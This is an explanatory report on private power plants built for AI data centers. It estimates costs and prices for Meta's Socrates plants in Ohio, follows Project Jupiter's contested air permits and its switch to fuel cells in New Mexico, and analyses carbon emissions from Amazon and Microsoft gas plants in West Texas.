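The first 200 MW entered service in late July 2026, on time and within budget according to Williams' *2Q 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). By early November both plants were running. Chad Zamarin, the company's chief executive, said the project had come fully online ahead of schedule, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026). It was ahead of the schedule from August, when Williams (2026) expected to finish in the fourth quarter. But Williams' *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025), a fact sheet for residents, set a third-quarter target for the whole project,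 so by that earlier schedule it was on time at best.

The Environmental Defense Fund analyzed regulatory filings for Elliott and Stevens and expects New Albany's private plants to release more NOx per unit of electricity than the larger gas plants that supply most of Ohio, even with the promised controls. The state's environmental agency says it modeled the plants' combined effect on air quality before issuing permits. Noise must stay within five decibels of the background level.

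Meta is adding more plants. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) describes a ten-year agreement for Socrates the Younger, due in the second half of 2028. Argus Media gives its capacity as 340 MW, while the siting board approved 250 MW. The larger figure probably includes spare machines. In *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*, Becker (2026) urged residents to oppose another plant, Neo, at a hearing in October. Neo's 500 MW would bring the combined capacity of the four Williams plants to 1,150 MW, slightly more than the 1 GW Becker gives for the data center they would serve.

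### Where the price estimate comes from

Neither company has announced a price. The investment bank Jefferies estimated it at $140 to $160 per megawatt-hour, a figure Elliott and Stevens published in March 2026. Jefferies analyst Paul Zimbardo told them the deal was among the most expensive he had come across. Later articles sometimes repeat the estimate as if it were the contract price.

At that price, the two plants would bring in $490 million to $560 million a year at full output. Meta has agreed to buy the power for at least ten years, so the contract would be worth roughly $5 billion to $5.6 billion. The plants' construction and operating costs provide a rough check on the estimate.

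### Building up a megawatt-hour

In late 2025 Williams enlarged the project by about $400 million, to $2 billion. That is $5,000 for each kilowatt promised to Meta, while Pandey and colleagues put the installed cost of machines of this type at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt. Spare capacity explains a good part of the gap. If Socrates North is the same size as its twin, Williams has installed about 612 MW to deliver 400 MW, at around $3,300 per installed kilowatt. The rest of the gap is probably the cost of the pipeline, two substations and building quickly.

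Socrates does not seem unusually expensive for Williams. In December 2026, Williams (2026) put the cost of its whole power business at about $17 billion for more than 5 GW, or at most $3,400 per kilowatt. This matches the Socrates figure well if the 5 GW includes spare machines.

Fisher and Abi-Nader credit Socrates South with 6,300 construction jobs and $640 million in wages and benefits. That amount is hard to fit into this budget because it would be almost two-thirds of one plant's share of the $2 billion. The figures more likely cover both plants or include jobs elsewhere in the economy.

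To recover an investment C over n years with a yearly return r, a plant has to earn

A = C · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

every year. Here C is $2 billion and n is ten years, the minimum length of the contract. For r there is one useful public number. Investors led by Blackstone are financing part of five Williams plants, Socrates included, at a cost to Williams of no more than 6.35% a year. Williams presumably wants more than that for its own share, so the table also shows 10%. The yearly amounts are $276 million and $325 million. At full output, the plants make about 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year.

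Fuel cost depends on efficiency. Small industrial turbines burn about 10,000 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, so every $1 per million Btu in the gas price adds $10 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. The table uses an assumed gas price of $4 per million Btu and assumed maintenance and staff costs of $12 per megawatt-hour.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | 6.35% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, capacity promised to Meta | $52 | $61 |
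| Capital, spare capacity | $27 | $32 |
| Fuel | $40 | $40 |
| Maintenance and staff | $12 | $12 |
| Total | $131 | $145 |

The figure in the spare capacity row is somewhat too high, because Williams would have needed the pipeline and substations anyway. The maintenance figure is the least reliable. Holbrook and colleagues report that a Caterpillar engine needs top-end work after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000, which is ten years of nearly constant running. The engines at Socrates are mostly on standby, so they should need less maintenance than that, but the turbines run all the time.

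These totals also apply only to plants that always run at full capacity. If Meta used 80% of the power, the capital cost per megawatt-hour would rise by a quarter, and the total would be about $150 to $168.

The Jefferies estimate is therefore believable if it includes gas. At $150 with gas included, the project would return about 11% a year over ten years, before tax. If Meta paid for the gas separately, the return would be about 20%, which seems too high for a sale to one of the world's richest companies.

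A large part of the price comes from the short contract. If Williams recovered its money over twenty years instead of ten, the capital cost at a 10% return would fall from $93 to $67 per megawatt-hour. The company's newest project, a 2.5 GW plant in Texas for an unnamed customer, has a twenty-year contract.

### The premium over grid power

Elliott and Stevens describe the estimated price as well above that of grid power, but they don't give a figure for grid power. A rough comparison is the cost of power from a new combined-cycle plant, the kind a utility would build, on the same assumptions. At $2,400 per kilowatt, recovered over thirty years at 10%, capital comes to $29 per megawatt-hour. Fuel comes to $23, because the plant burns much less gas. With the same $12 for maintenance, the total is $64, before the cost of transmission lines and reserves. Older plants that have paid for themselves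 can sell power for less.

A delivered grid price of $60 to $100 per megawatt-hour is therefore a reasonable range to test, though it is an assumption, not AEP Ohio's tariff. A 200 MW data center running at full load uses 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year. If private power costs $150 per megawatt-hour and grid power costs $80, the private plant costs an extra $123 million a year.

### What a gigawatt earns

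SemiAnalysis has published two very different figures for the revenue to be weighed against the cost of private power. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put it at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that a gigawatt can yield $100 billion.

The lower figure is for AI cloud services, essentially the rent for the chips. The higher one is what a model developer, such as Anthropic, can charge its customers for requests run on those chips. The figures differ tenfold because they measure different revenue, not because the value of a data center rose that much in nine months. Holbrook and colleagues put the developer's gross margin at over 90%, which leaves up to $10 billion in direct costs, about the same as the rent. The developer pays the cloud company out of its own revenue, so adding the two figures would count the same money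 twice.

The $100 billion per gigawatt is also closer to a ceiling than an average. A gigawatt earns that much in a year only if its chips are busy with paying customers, and one used to train new models earns nothing directly. SemiAnalysis had forecast more than 28 GW of AI power demand in the United States by 2026. At $100 billion each, those gigawatts would earn $2.8 trillion a year, far more than the AI industry does. SemiAnalysis sells research to this industry, and both articles advertise that research, so its more dramatic numbers deserve some caution.

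Holbrook and colleagues use the higher figure to argue that a developer can earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days. At the cloud rate, this would take about five and a half months. Neither rate fits Meta especially well, because Meta makes most of its money from advertising and uses much of its computing for its own products.

### When the premium stops paying

Pandey and colleagues calculate that opening 200 MW of capacity six months early is worth $1 billion to $1.2 billion at cloud rates. Opening early looks like an easy decision when the extra electricity cost is $123 million a year. If Meta had to pay that premium for only one year, the data center would need to earn $1.2 million per megawatt a year during those six months to cover it, about a tenth of the cloud rate.

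But Meta has to pay the premium for ten years, for a total of $1.23 billion. That is slightly more than all the revenue from the six months gained, and some of that revenue has to pay for staff, repairs and electricity.

The table shows how much a data center has to earn for private power to break even over ten years. Earnings here are revenue minus running costs, with electricity counted at the grid price. The required earnings equal the premium divided by 200 MW and by the years gained.

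| Assumed grid price per MWh | Premium over ten years | Six months gained | One year gained | Five years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $1.58 billion | $15.8 million per MW a year | $7.9 million | $1.6 million |
| $80 | $1.23 billion | $12.3 million | $6.1 million | $1.2 million |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | $8.8 million | $4.4 million | $0.9 million |

At cloud rates of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, a six-month head start alone would not justify the contract unless grid power were expensive. A full year probably would. The table slightly understates the case for private power because the extra revenue arrives at the start, while the premium is spread over a decade. If future payments are discounted at 10% a year, the middle figure for six months falls from $12.3 million to $7.5 million. At the model developers' rate of $100 million per megawatt, private power is worth the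 premium in every case.

The argument for Socrates is much stronger than in the usual six-month example, because Meta stood to gain more than six months. If the realistic alternative was a grid connection in late 2031, Meta gained about five years, and the data center would justify the premium even if it earned a small fraction of the cloud rate. The argument is weakest for a company that signs a ten-year off-grid contract to save a few months.

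### If gas becomes expensive

Each $1 increase per million Btu in the price of gas would add about $35 million a year to the cost of running both plants. Meta and Williams have not made public the contract terms that determine how they share that risk. A fixed price would leave the risk with Williams, though it has experience in the gas business and can buy gas in advance.

Grid power would also become more expensive, since much of it comes from gas. But each dollar added to the gas price raises the cost of power from a combined-cycle plant by only $5.70 per megawatt-hour, compared with $10 at Socrates, so a rise in gas prices widens the premium. Elliott and Stevens note that private plants could help cause such a rise by adding to demand for gas.

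### If the plant has no user

Meta has to pay Williams for the power even if it doesn't use it. If it stopped using both plants after five years, it would still have to cover roughly $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion in capital costs over the remaining five. Meta can afford that, but a smaller company with the same contract might not be able to, and then the plants' owners would bear the loss.

Funds managed by Blackstone, together with Apollo and KKR, are taking 49% of the five projects, according to Davis Polk's *Williams $5.34 billion investment in Power Innovation JV from Blackstone*. About $4.4 billion of their money pays for construction and another $900 million goes to Williams, which can buy them out from 2033. The investors accept a return of at most 6.35% on a new type of power plant, so they must regard the customers' payments as nearly certain.

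If grid power cost $80 per megawatt-hour when it arrived, it would be cheaper for Meta to keep burning gas at Socrates until the contract ended. Meta would owe the capital payments either way, so the only added expense of using the plant would be fuel and maintenance, about $52 per megawatt-hour. With grid power at $80, switching would save money only if gas cost more than $6.80 per million Btu.

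After the contract ends, Williams could sell power to the grid. A representative told S&P Global that connecting such plants later is an important part of the company's long-term strategy. Connecting them may be slow in Ohio. According to Fisher and Abi-Nader, no gas plant over 100 MW that joined PJM's queue since 2018 had started operating by early 2026.

Williams could also sell the machines, which are small enough to move. Developers now pay a premium for turbines from failed projects, but only because turbines are scarce. If demand for AI fell sharply, many private plants would lose their users at about the same time, and their owners would all be trying to sell at once. Pandey and colleagues list Williams among the companies that placed bulk orders for turbines in an earlier boom, from 1997 to 2002, when the internet was expected to need enormous amounts of electricity. The orders dried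 up after the dot-com crash.

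## Project Jupiter: a plant redesigned for its air permit

Ohio regulators took about three months to approve Meta's first private gas plant. In New Mexico, the developer of Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI, applied for its first air permits in November 2025 and was still waiting for one in early December 2026. By then it had replaced its plans for two gas-burning power plants with a 2.45 GW fuel cell plant. The new plant would emit very little NOx but still millions of tons of carbon dioxide, and it depends on a gas pipeline that is behind schedule.

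The campus is near Santa Teresa, close to the borders with Texas and Mexico. In October, crews were working on the data center, but construction of the power plant had not started, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026).

### How air permits are tiered

xAI argued that its turbines at Southaven needed no permit because they were mobile. Project Jupiter's developer accepted that it needed a permit and tried to qualify for an easier one. Which permit a plant needs depends mainly on its potential to emit. For a gas plant running all 8,760 hours of the year, the calculation is simple:

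tons per year = MW × 1,000 × 8,760 × grams per kWh ÷ 907,185

The last number is the number of grams in a short ton, the 2,000-pound unit that US permits use. Engines and turbines with catalysts can limit NOx emissions to 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 250 MW plant has a potential to emit of about 241 tons of NOx a year.

The Clean Air Act and the federal rules under it set the lines in the table. They apply to each pollutant separately.

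| Permit | Who needs it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| State construction permit | plants below the lines for the two stricter construction permits | proof that the plant will meet air standards |
| Strict construction permit, where the air meets federal standards | plants with 250 tons a year of one pollutant, or 100 tons in certain industries | best available controls and detailed modeling |
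| Strict construction permit, where the air fails a standard | 100 tons a year, falling to 50, 25 or 10 tons for ozone-forming pollutants as ozone gets worse | the lowest emission rate achievable, and cuts at other sources to offset the new pollution |
| Operating permit | generally 100 tons a year of one pollutant, or 10 tons of one hazardous pollutant | one document with all the plant's limits, and regular reports on compliance |

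The 100-ton threshold for construction permits applies to 28 kinds of industrial plant, including fossil-fuel power plants that make steam. Regulators generally put combined-cycle plants in this last category, so a combined-cycle plant can need the strict permit at 100 tons, while a plant with simple-cycle turbines or piston engines needs it only at 250. This gives developers in a hurry another reason to choose the less efficient equipment.

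A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year can avoid the strict permit by accepting an enforceable limit that keeps it below that threshold. At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 300 MW plant could emit 290 tons a year. Limiting it to just under 7,560 hours a year at full load would keep it below 250. An hours limit suits a plant that runs only when demand peaks, but a data center needs power day and night, so its developer will usually prefer a yearly cap on the whole plant's emissions. The plant can meet this cap because some of its machines are spares. If it exceeds the cap, the owner has violated the permit and may need the strict one.

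Developers accept such limits largely to save time. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for the strict permit, and the applicant may first have to measure the local air for up to a year. Two years of preparation and review would defeat much of the purpose for a company building its own plant to avoid waiting for the grid.

### Two plants just under the line

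The developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, was formerly called Acoma LLC, according to *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application*, a report that Cimino (2026) submitted to the state for a local advocacy group. In November 2025, Acoma filed separate applications for two gas-burning plants on the same campus, each with potential emissions just under 250 tons a year. After the New Mexico Environment Department objected, the developer revised the applications to cap each plant at 245 tons.

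A 245-ton cap leaves a margin of only 2% and is hard for a plant of this size to meet. If the two plants had supplied the same 2.45 GW as the later design, they could have emitted only about 0.02 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour at full output. xAI's permanent turbines at Southaven, which have catalysts and the strict kind of permit, are allowed to emit nearly twice as much per kilowatt-hour. The developer would have needed unusually clean turbines or had to run the plants below capacity on average.

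Splitting the project in two mattered as much as the caps, because together the plants could have emitted 490 tons a year, almost twice the threshold. Under federal rules, regulators treat equipment as one source if it belongs to the same industry, is under common control, and is on adjoining or nearby land. One company had applied for both plants, and both were to generate electricity, so the case for treating them separately must have depended mostly on their locations, which is a weak argument for two plants serving one campus.

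Outsiders had trouble checking the calculations. Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access* (2025) reports that large parts of both applications were redacted. The law center, a nonprofit, asked the state to make the redacted parts public, give notice in English and Spanish, and extend the usual 30-day comment period.

By late March the state had received more than 7,000 comments. Environment Secretary James Kenney approved a public hearing and moved the decision deadline from April 22 to July 21, as Prokop reported in *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (2026). The developer withdrew both applications in April, before the hearing.

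### What the fuel cells change

The new application covers a single plant of Bloom Energy fuel cells. The table gives estimates of the plant's potential to emit from the state's legal notice for the application. A member of the public, Blackwood, attached the notice to a comment opposing the permit.

| Pollutant | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 161.2 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 124.0 |
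| Fine particles | 75.4 |
| NOx | 37.2 |
| Hazardous air pollutants, all together | 1.4 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 0.1 |

Most NOx forms when a hot flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, so Bloom's flameless cells produce very little of it. An annual total of 37.2 tons of NOx is about 0.0016 grams per kilowatt-hour for a plant running at 2.45 GW all year. At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plant of that size would emit nearly 2,400 tons a year.

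No pollutant comes close to 250 tons, so the developer no longer has to split the project or accept an emissions cap just below that threshold. The plant still needs an operating permit because its emissions of carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds exceed 100 tons. These come mainly from fuel that the cells do not fully convert.

The volatile organic compounds could matter more than the NOx, because they also help form ozone. In 2018 the EPA designated nearby Sunland Park as an area that fails its ozone standard. Inside such an area, 124 tons would be enough to require the stricter construction permit and offsets. The state's notice does not include New Mexico's rule for these areas among the regulations that apply to the plant, so the department presumably considers the site to be outside that area.

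Jupiter's particle estimate is surprisingly high for a plant without a flame. xAI's permanent turbines have about half Jupiter's capacity and a permit figure of nearly 20 tons, so Jupiter's estimate is almost twice as high per megawatt. Fuel cells are unlikely to be that much worse. The engineers for the two projects probably made different assumptions, which is another reason to distrust the low figure at Southaven.

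### What they do not change

Fuel cells can run on hydrogen or on biogas from waste, but the application relies on natural gas from pipelines, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). Fuel cells turn almost all the carbon in that gas into carbon dioxide, just as burning it would. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) puts the plant's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's.

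That projection looks somewhat high for 2.45 GW. At full output all year, the plant would make about 21.5 million megawatt-hours. Fuel cells use 6,000 to 7,000 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, and each million Btu releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. The plant would therefore emit 7.5 million to 8.8 million tons a year. The projection may allow for spare cells or for the efficiency that cells lose as they age. On the same basis, simple-cycle turbines would emit 10.7 million to 12.8 million tons, and a combined-cycle plant about 7.2 million. Switching to fuel cells thus cuts carbon dioxide by perhaps 30% compared with simple-cycle turbines, but not compared with a combined-cycle plant, the kind a utility would build.

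The state's legal notice lists the plant's greenhouse gas emissions only as more than 75,000 tons a year. Under federal rules, that has been the level above which a plant that already needs the strict construction permit must also control its greenhouse gases. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases cannot trigger the strict permit by themselves. A plant can therefore emit more than a hundred times the 75,000 tons and still qualify for the easier permit, which doesn't require a review of its carbon dioxide. To qualify, it must keep its NOx below 250 tons a year and its other conventional pollutants below their own thresholds.

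At $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, 2.45 GW of fuel cells costs $7 billion to $10 billion, about twice as much as small turbines. Fuel cells burn less gas, which would save about $245 million a year at an assumed $4 per million Btu, but the developer would need more than fifteen years to recover the extra capital from fuel savings alone. The switch makes financial sense only if it lets the plant open sooner or get a permit it otherwise couldn't. It also ties the project to one supplier, Bloom, which would need about two and a half years to make this many cells at its mid-2026 rate of production, even if it had no other customers.

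### The hearing

The state first planned to issue the new permit by August 25, 2026. Its preliminary review had found that the plant would meet air quality standards. In July, however, it scheduled a public hearing for October 19, with a decision due by November 23. Oracle accused the project's opponents of "foot-dragging" (Bowling, 2026, *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*).

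At the developer's request, the hearing officer, Max Shepherd, moved the hearing up to September (Bowling's *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center’s air quality permit application rescheduled* (2026)). New Energy Economy, an environmental group in Santa Fe, complained to the New Mexico Supreme Court that Shepherd had sped up the schedule while refusing its requests for discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. The group called the result a "trial by ambush". The court halted the permit proceedings on August 23, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court*. Shepherd stepped down the next day after a complaint of bias (Bowling's *Contested New Mexico hearing officer for Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing* (2026)).

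The developer asked the court to let part of the case go ahead, but the justices unanimously refused on September 1 (Bowling, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). New Energy Economy's director, Mariel Nanasi, called this "an important victory for due process". On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay and denied the group's challenge (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports that two challenges failed that day. The opponents still gained a new hearing officer and more time, since the September hearing date had passed. The new officer set the hearing for December 7 and reserved the first day for public comment (Bowling, *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*, 2026).

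In October another problem appeared in emails from Environment Department staff. They noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Concentrations describe how much pollution people near the plant would breathe, which depends on the wind, the terrain, and the height and position of the exhaust outlets. The type of permit depends instead on the tons emitted per year. The doubling weakens the preliminary finding that the plant would comply with air standards, because that finding relied on the developer's earlier analysis. The plant may still comply, since the first estimates may have been far below the limits.

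The November 23 decision never came. The developer revised its application, waived the deadline, and joined the Environment Department in asking to postpone the December hearing (Willis, *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*, 2026). This was the first time the developers had asked for a delay, and the completed buildings still had no power (Gentin, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026). The request makes Oracle's complaint about foot-dragging harder to sustain. The lawsuits delayed the project by some weeks in late summer, but in both rounds the developer changed the power plant's application after filing it.

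### The Green Chile pipeline

Even with a permit, the plant could not run without the Green Chile pipeline, which is meant to bring gas to the campus. *New Mexico delays decision on data center air permits* (Prokop, 2026) gives its length as 17 miles, slightly shorter than the new pipe for Meta's plants in Ohio. Length is seldom the main difficulty, because a pipeline needs permission to cross every parcel on its route and one obstacle can hold up the whole line. Green Chile's route was blocked, and the project missed its target date of August 15.

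Fuel cells ease the gas supply problem only a little. At full output, 2.45 GW of them would use roughly 340 million to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, compared with 480 million to 580 million for small turbines. Until a pipeline is ready, trucks could perhaps bring enough compressed gas for a first building. They could not supply the whole campus, because even a large trailer carries well under a million cubic feet, and a plant of this size would need hundreds of deliveries a day.

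In early August, New Energy Economy asked Shepherd, the hearing officer, to throw out the air permit application because the pipeline had no legal authorization. Shepherd ordered the developer and a state agency to answer questions about the gas supply, including whether a lawful alternative source existed. He withdrew the order within a week, and the group asked him to restore it (Searchlight New Mexico, *Project Jupiter hearing officer reverses course on air quality permit application*).

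The group's argument is somewhat circular. Prokop reports that the pipeline depends on approval of the air permit. If the state refused to consider the permit until the pipeline was authorized, both could stall. In addition, an air permit limits what a plant may emit if it runs and does not guarantee that it will have fuel. Texas regularly permits generators whose owners have not contracted for enough gas.

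Shepherd's question was still reasonable. If the developer had to bring in gas another way, it might need compressors, storage tanks or heavy truck traffic that the application does not describe, and some of that equipment would add to the site's emissions. A regulator can't judge those effects without knowing how the gas will arrive.

### What each side wants the state to weigh

Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) urges approval, arguing that the campus will bring jobs, public revenue and investment to the county and help the United States stay at the forefront of AI. The developer argued during the court case that pausing the permit only harmed New Mexico residents. The redesign is the developer's better argument. Opponents had objected to pollution from two gas-burning plants, and the developer replaced them, at considerable expense, with one that would emit less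 than a tenth as much NOx as the old caps allowed.

For many opponents, the redesign does not address the main problem. *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (Ceballos, 2026), written for the environmental group Earthworks, warns that the project would be a fossil fuel polluter for decades to come. Fuel cells do not resolve that concern. Blackwood objects that the project would use more water than the state can spare. Cimino asks the department to deny the permit or at least carry out a much broader environmental review first.

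An air permit covers little of this. In its notice, the state tells commenters to explain how their concerns relate to air quality regulations. Jobs, leadership in AI and water do not count under those rules, and carbon dioxide counts for very little. If the plant meets the air standards and the developer has followed the procedure, the department has few grounds to refuse the permit. This partly explains why opponents have concentrated on redactions, discovery, the hearing officer and the pipeline, where they can win or at least delay the developer.

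### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has also faced permit delays at its data center in Vineland, New Jersey, and has also switched to fuel cells. The reason to switch is even stronger in New Jersey, which has long had trouble meeting the federal ozone standard and treats a plant as a major source at 25 tons a year of NOx or of volatile organic compounds. A plant that emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour reaches that threshold at 26 MW, far too little for a large AI data center.

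A plant with fuel cells as clean as Jupiter's could grow to about 1.6 GW before its NOx emissions reached 25 tons. Its volatile organic compounds would reach that limit at around 490 MW. A fuel cell plant of several hundred megawatts could therefore stay under New Jersey's limits, but a campus the size of Project Jupiter would again need the strict permit.

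## Amazon and Microsoft in West Texas: carbon emissions

In January 2026, Texas allowed the developer Pacifico Energy to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year from a gas plant at GW Ranch, a site in Pecos County. That is more than three times the amount projected for Project Jupiter. The plant will supply Amazon, and Chevron is building another for Microsoft about 30 miles to the west. Day and Chediak estimate from regulatory filings that the two plants could together emit up to 45 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. (This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) Washington State, where Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters, emits slightly more than twice as much.

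### How Cleanview traced GW Ranch to Amazon

Amazon's part in the project became public in August 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, describes how Cleanview discovered it. Amazon had filed three permits with the state that week to construct data center buildings, with work to begin immediately. Cleanview searched satellite images and found newly cleared land at the location given in GW Ranch's air permit records. It then asked Amazon, which confirmed that it had acquired the site and would buy the plant's power. The "7.5 GW" Amazon plant in AFP's report is therefore GW Ranch, whose exact figure is 7.65 GW.

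That figure is the nameplate capacity of 35 turbines, averaging about 219 MW each. The permit also lists a nominal output of 5 GW, which is a better guide to how much power Amazon could use. By nameplate capacity, GW Ranch would be larger than any gas plant operating in the United States, according to CTV News, though SoftBank is involved in plans for a 9.2 GW plant in Ohio. Pacifico aims to deliver the first power in the first half of 2027, according to Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S*. The campaign group Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon expects about 1 GW in 2027 and 5 GW by 2031, according to its page *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*.

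Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Chevron's 2.67 GW plant for 20 years, according to Webb (2026) in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. The plant is near the town of Pecos, which is in Reeves County, not neighboring Pecos County.

### What the two plants are likely to emit

GW Ranch's permitted emissions of 33 million short tons equal about 30 million metric tons. If all 35 turbines ran at full power all year, they would generate 67 million megawatt-hours of electricity. That works out to 0.45 metric tons per megawatt-hour, which is what an efficient gas turbine emits without a steam stage. The permitted amount therefore seems to be based on every turbine, including spares, running at full power all year.

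At the nominal 5 GW, the same turbines would emit about 20 million metric tons a year. That is roughly as much as the highest-emitting US power plant in 2024, the James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, which released just over 20 million tons that year. GW Ranch's permit would allow about 50% more. In 2027, with 1 GW running, GW Ranch would emit about 4 million metric tons a year.

The figure for Microsoft's plant is harder to explain. Subtracting GW Ranch's 30 million metric tons from the combined 45 million leaves 15 million for the Chevron plant. A 2.67 GW plant could emit that much only if its efficiency were about 28%, which would be very poor for new equipment. Chevron's filing may cover a larger plant, since The Texas Tribune gives the size of Chevron's planned complex as 2.5 to 5 GW. Day and Chediak may instead have added GW Ranch's 33 million short tons as if they were metric.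 That would leave 12 million metric tons for Chevron, or 0.51 metric tons per megawatt-hour, a normal rate for simple-cycle turbines.

### Why Texas leads

Project Jupiter has been waiting for a 17-mile pipeline, while GW Ranch has cheap gas nearby in the Permian Basin, one of the country's main oil and gas regions. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told The Texas Tribune that developers were often building "directly at the source of gas supply". Some gas companies have entered the business themselves, as Chevron has with Microsoft. The pipeline company Energy Transfer signed its first contract to supply gas to a data center, for a 1,200 MW plant near New Braunfels, according to Inside Climate News' *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*.

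Permits also come quickly. Documents that Thomas links to show that Pacifico applied on August 4, 2025, and was approved on January 21, 2026, less than six months later. The permit number indicates the strict kind of construction permit, for which federal law allows a year of review. Other developers have used a simpler type. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* counts at least 15 gas plants planned for Texas data centers and reports that nine of them could together emit more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year under their permits.

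The state has also favored gas with public money. In 2023 lawmakers created a $5 billion fund to finance new gas plants but not wind or solar farms, and added another $5 billion in 2025. Several bills to restrict wind and solar failed, and Texas still built a great deal of both, while its gas capacity stayed flat for 20 years.

By the start of 2025, Global Energy Monitor had identified 42 new gas projects in Texas, none of them at a data center. Floodlight later reported that the state had more than 80 GW of gas plants in development, more than any country except China, and that roughly half of that capacity was for data centers.

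### What Governor Abbott paused

Governor Abbott ordered two pauses in 2026. The first, on August 3, applied to data centers seeking a grid connection. Regulators had to finish an audit before any such project could move forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). In practice, the audit covers the 250 to 300 projects in ERCOT's Batch Zero, which have about 200 GW of demand (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026). The pause did not affect data centers already operating, according to the law firm Linklaters. Projects with their own power were exempt because they did not need the grid, according to TechSpot.

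This first pause may have increased carbon emissions, because it lengthened the wait for the grid but still allowed off-grid power, which in Texas nearly always comes from gas. Abbott had encouraged data centers to build their own generation. In his August order, he asks developers what type of generation they plan, but not about greenhouse gases.

The second pause did apply to off-grid plants. On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits and construction stormwater permits, to stop approving data center projects until the reviews were complete. GW Ranch already had its air permit. In October, two advocacy groups noticed that some construction permits were still being approved. The commission said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming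 environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

Abbott lost his reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the vote. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Abbott's office notified the commission on November 13 and that permits had resumed by November 16. Three days later, Texas approved VoltaGrid's 620 engines for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County.

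The pause on grid connections was still in place in early December. ERCOT planned to report its findings on December 10, and state utility regulators were to discuss them a week later. Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that Hinojosa wants approvals to stop until the legislature, which meets in January, has passed new protections. If those protections cover grid connections but not air permits, they could push more developers toward private gas plants.

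### The national estimate

Day and Chediak estimated that the 99 proposed plants on BloombergNEF's list would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. They assumed a capacity factor of 60%, meaning that the plants would produce 60% of what they could if they ran flat out all year. The calculation is

126 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 ≈ 662 terawatt-hours

318 million tons ÷ 662 million megawatt-hours ≈ 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour.

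An emission rate of 0.48 corresponds to about 9,050 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, well within the usual range for small simple-cycle turbines. The 60% comes from the gas industry's average and is reasonable for these plants, though perhaps slightly high. Data centers run day and night, but few draw their maximum all year, and private plants have many spare machines. GW Ranch's nominal output is 65% of its nameplate capacity, as is the output that Williams promised Meta from Socrates South. Day and Chediak's upper case, in which every generator runs at full capacity, is much less likely.

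The larger uncertainty is how many of the plants developers will build. The table applies the same two rates to smaller amounts of capacity. The third row uses Thomas's estimate that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically gone into operation. For comparison, US power plants emitted about 1,485 million metric tons in 2025.

| Plants included | Capacity | Electricity per year | CO₂ per year, metric tons | Compared with 2025 US power emissions |
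|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating in October 2026 | 4.9 GW | 26 TWh | 12 million | 0.8% |
| Operating or under construction in October 2026 | 20.7 GW | 109 TWh | 52 million | 3.5% |
| 30% of BloombergNEF's list | 38 GW | 199 TWh | 95 million | 6.4% |
| All of BloombergNEF's list | 126 GW | 662 TWh | 318 million | 21% |

The headline figure of a fifth is therefore an estimate of what developers have proposed. The 3.5% figure is firmer, though some plants Cleanview counts as under construction may have no generators yet. AFP's figure of "over 200 million tons" for 97 GW is consistent with these rates if the plants run a little less than half the time.

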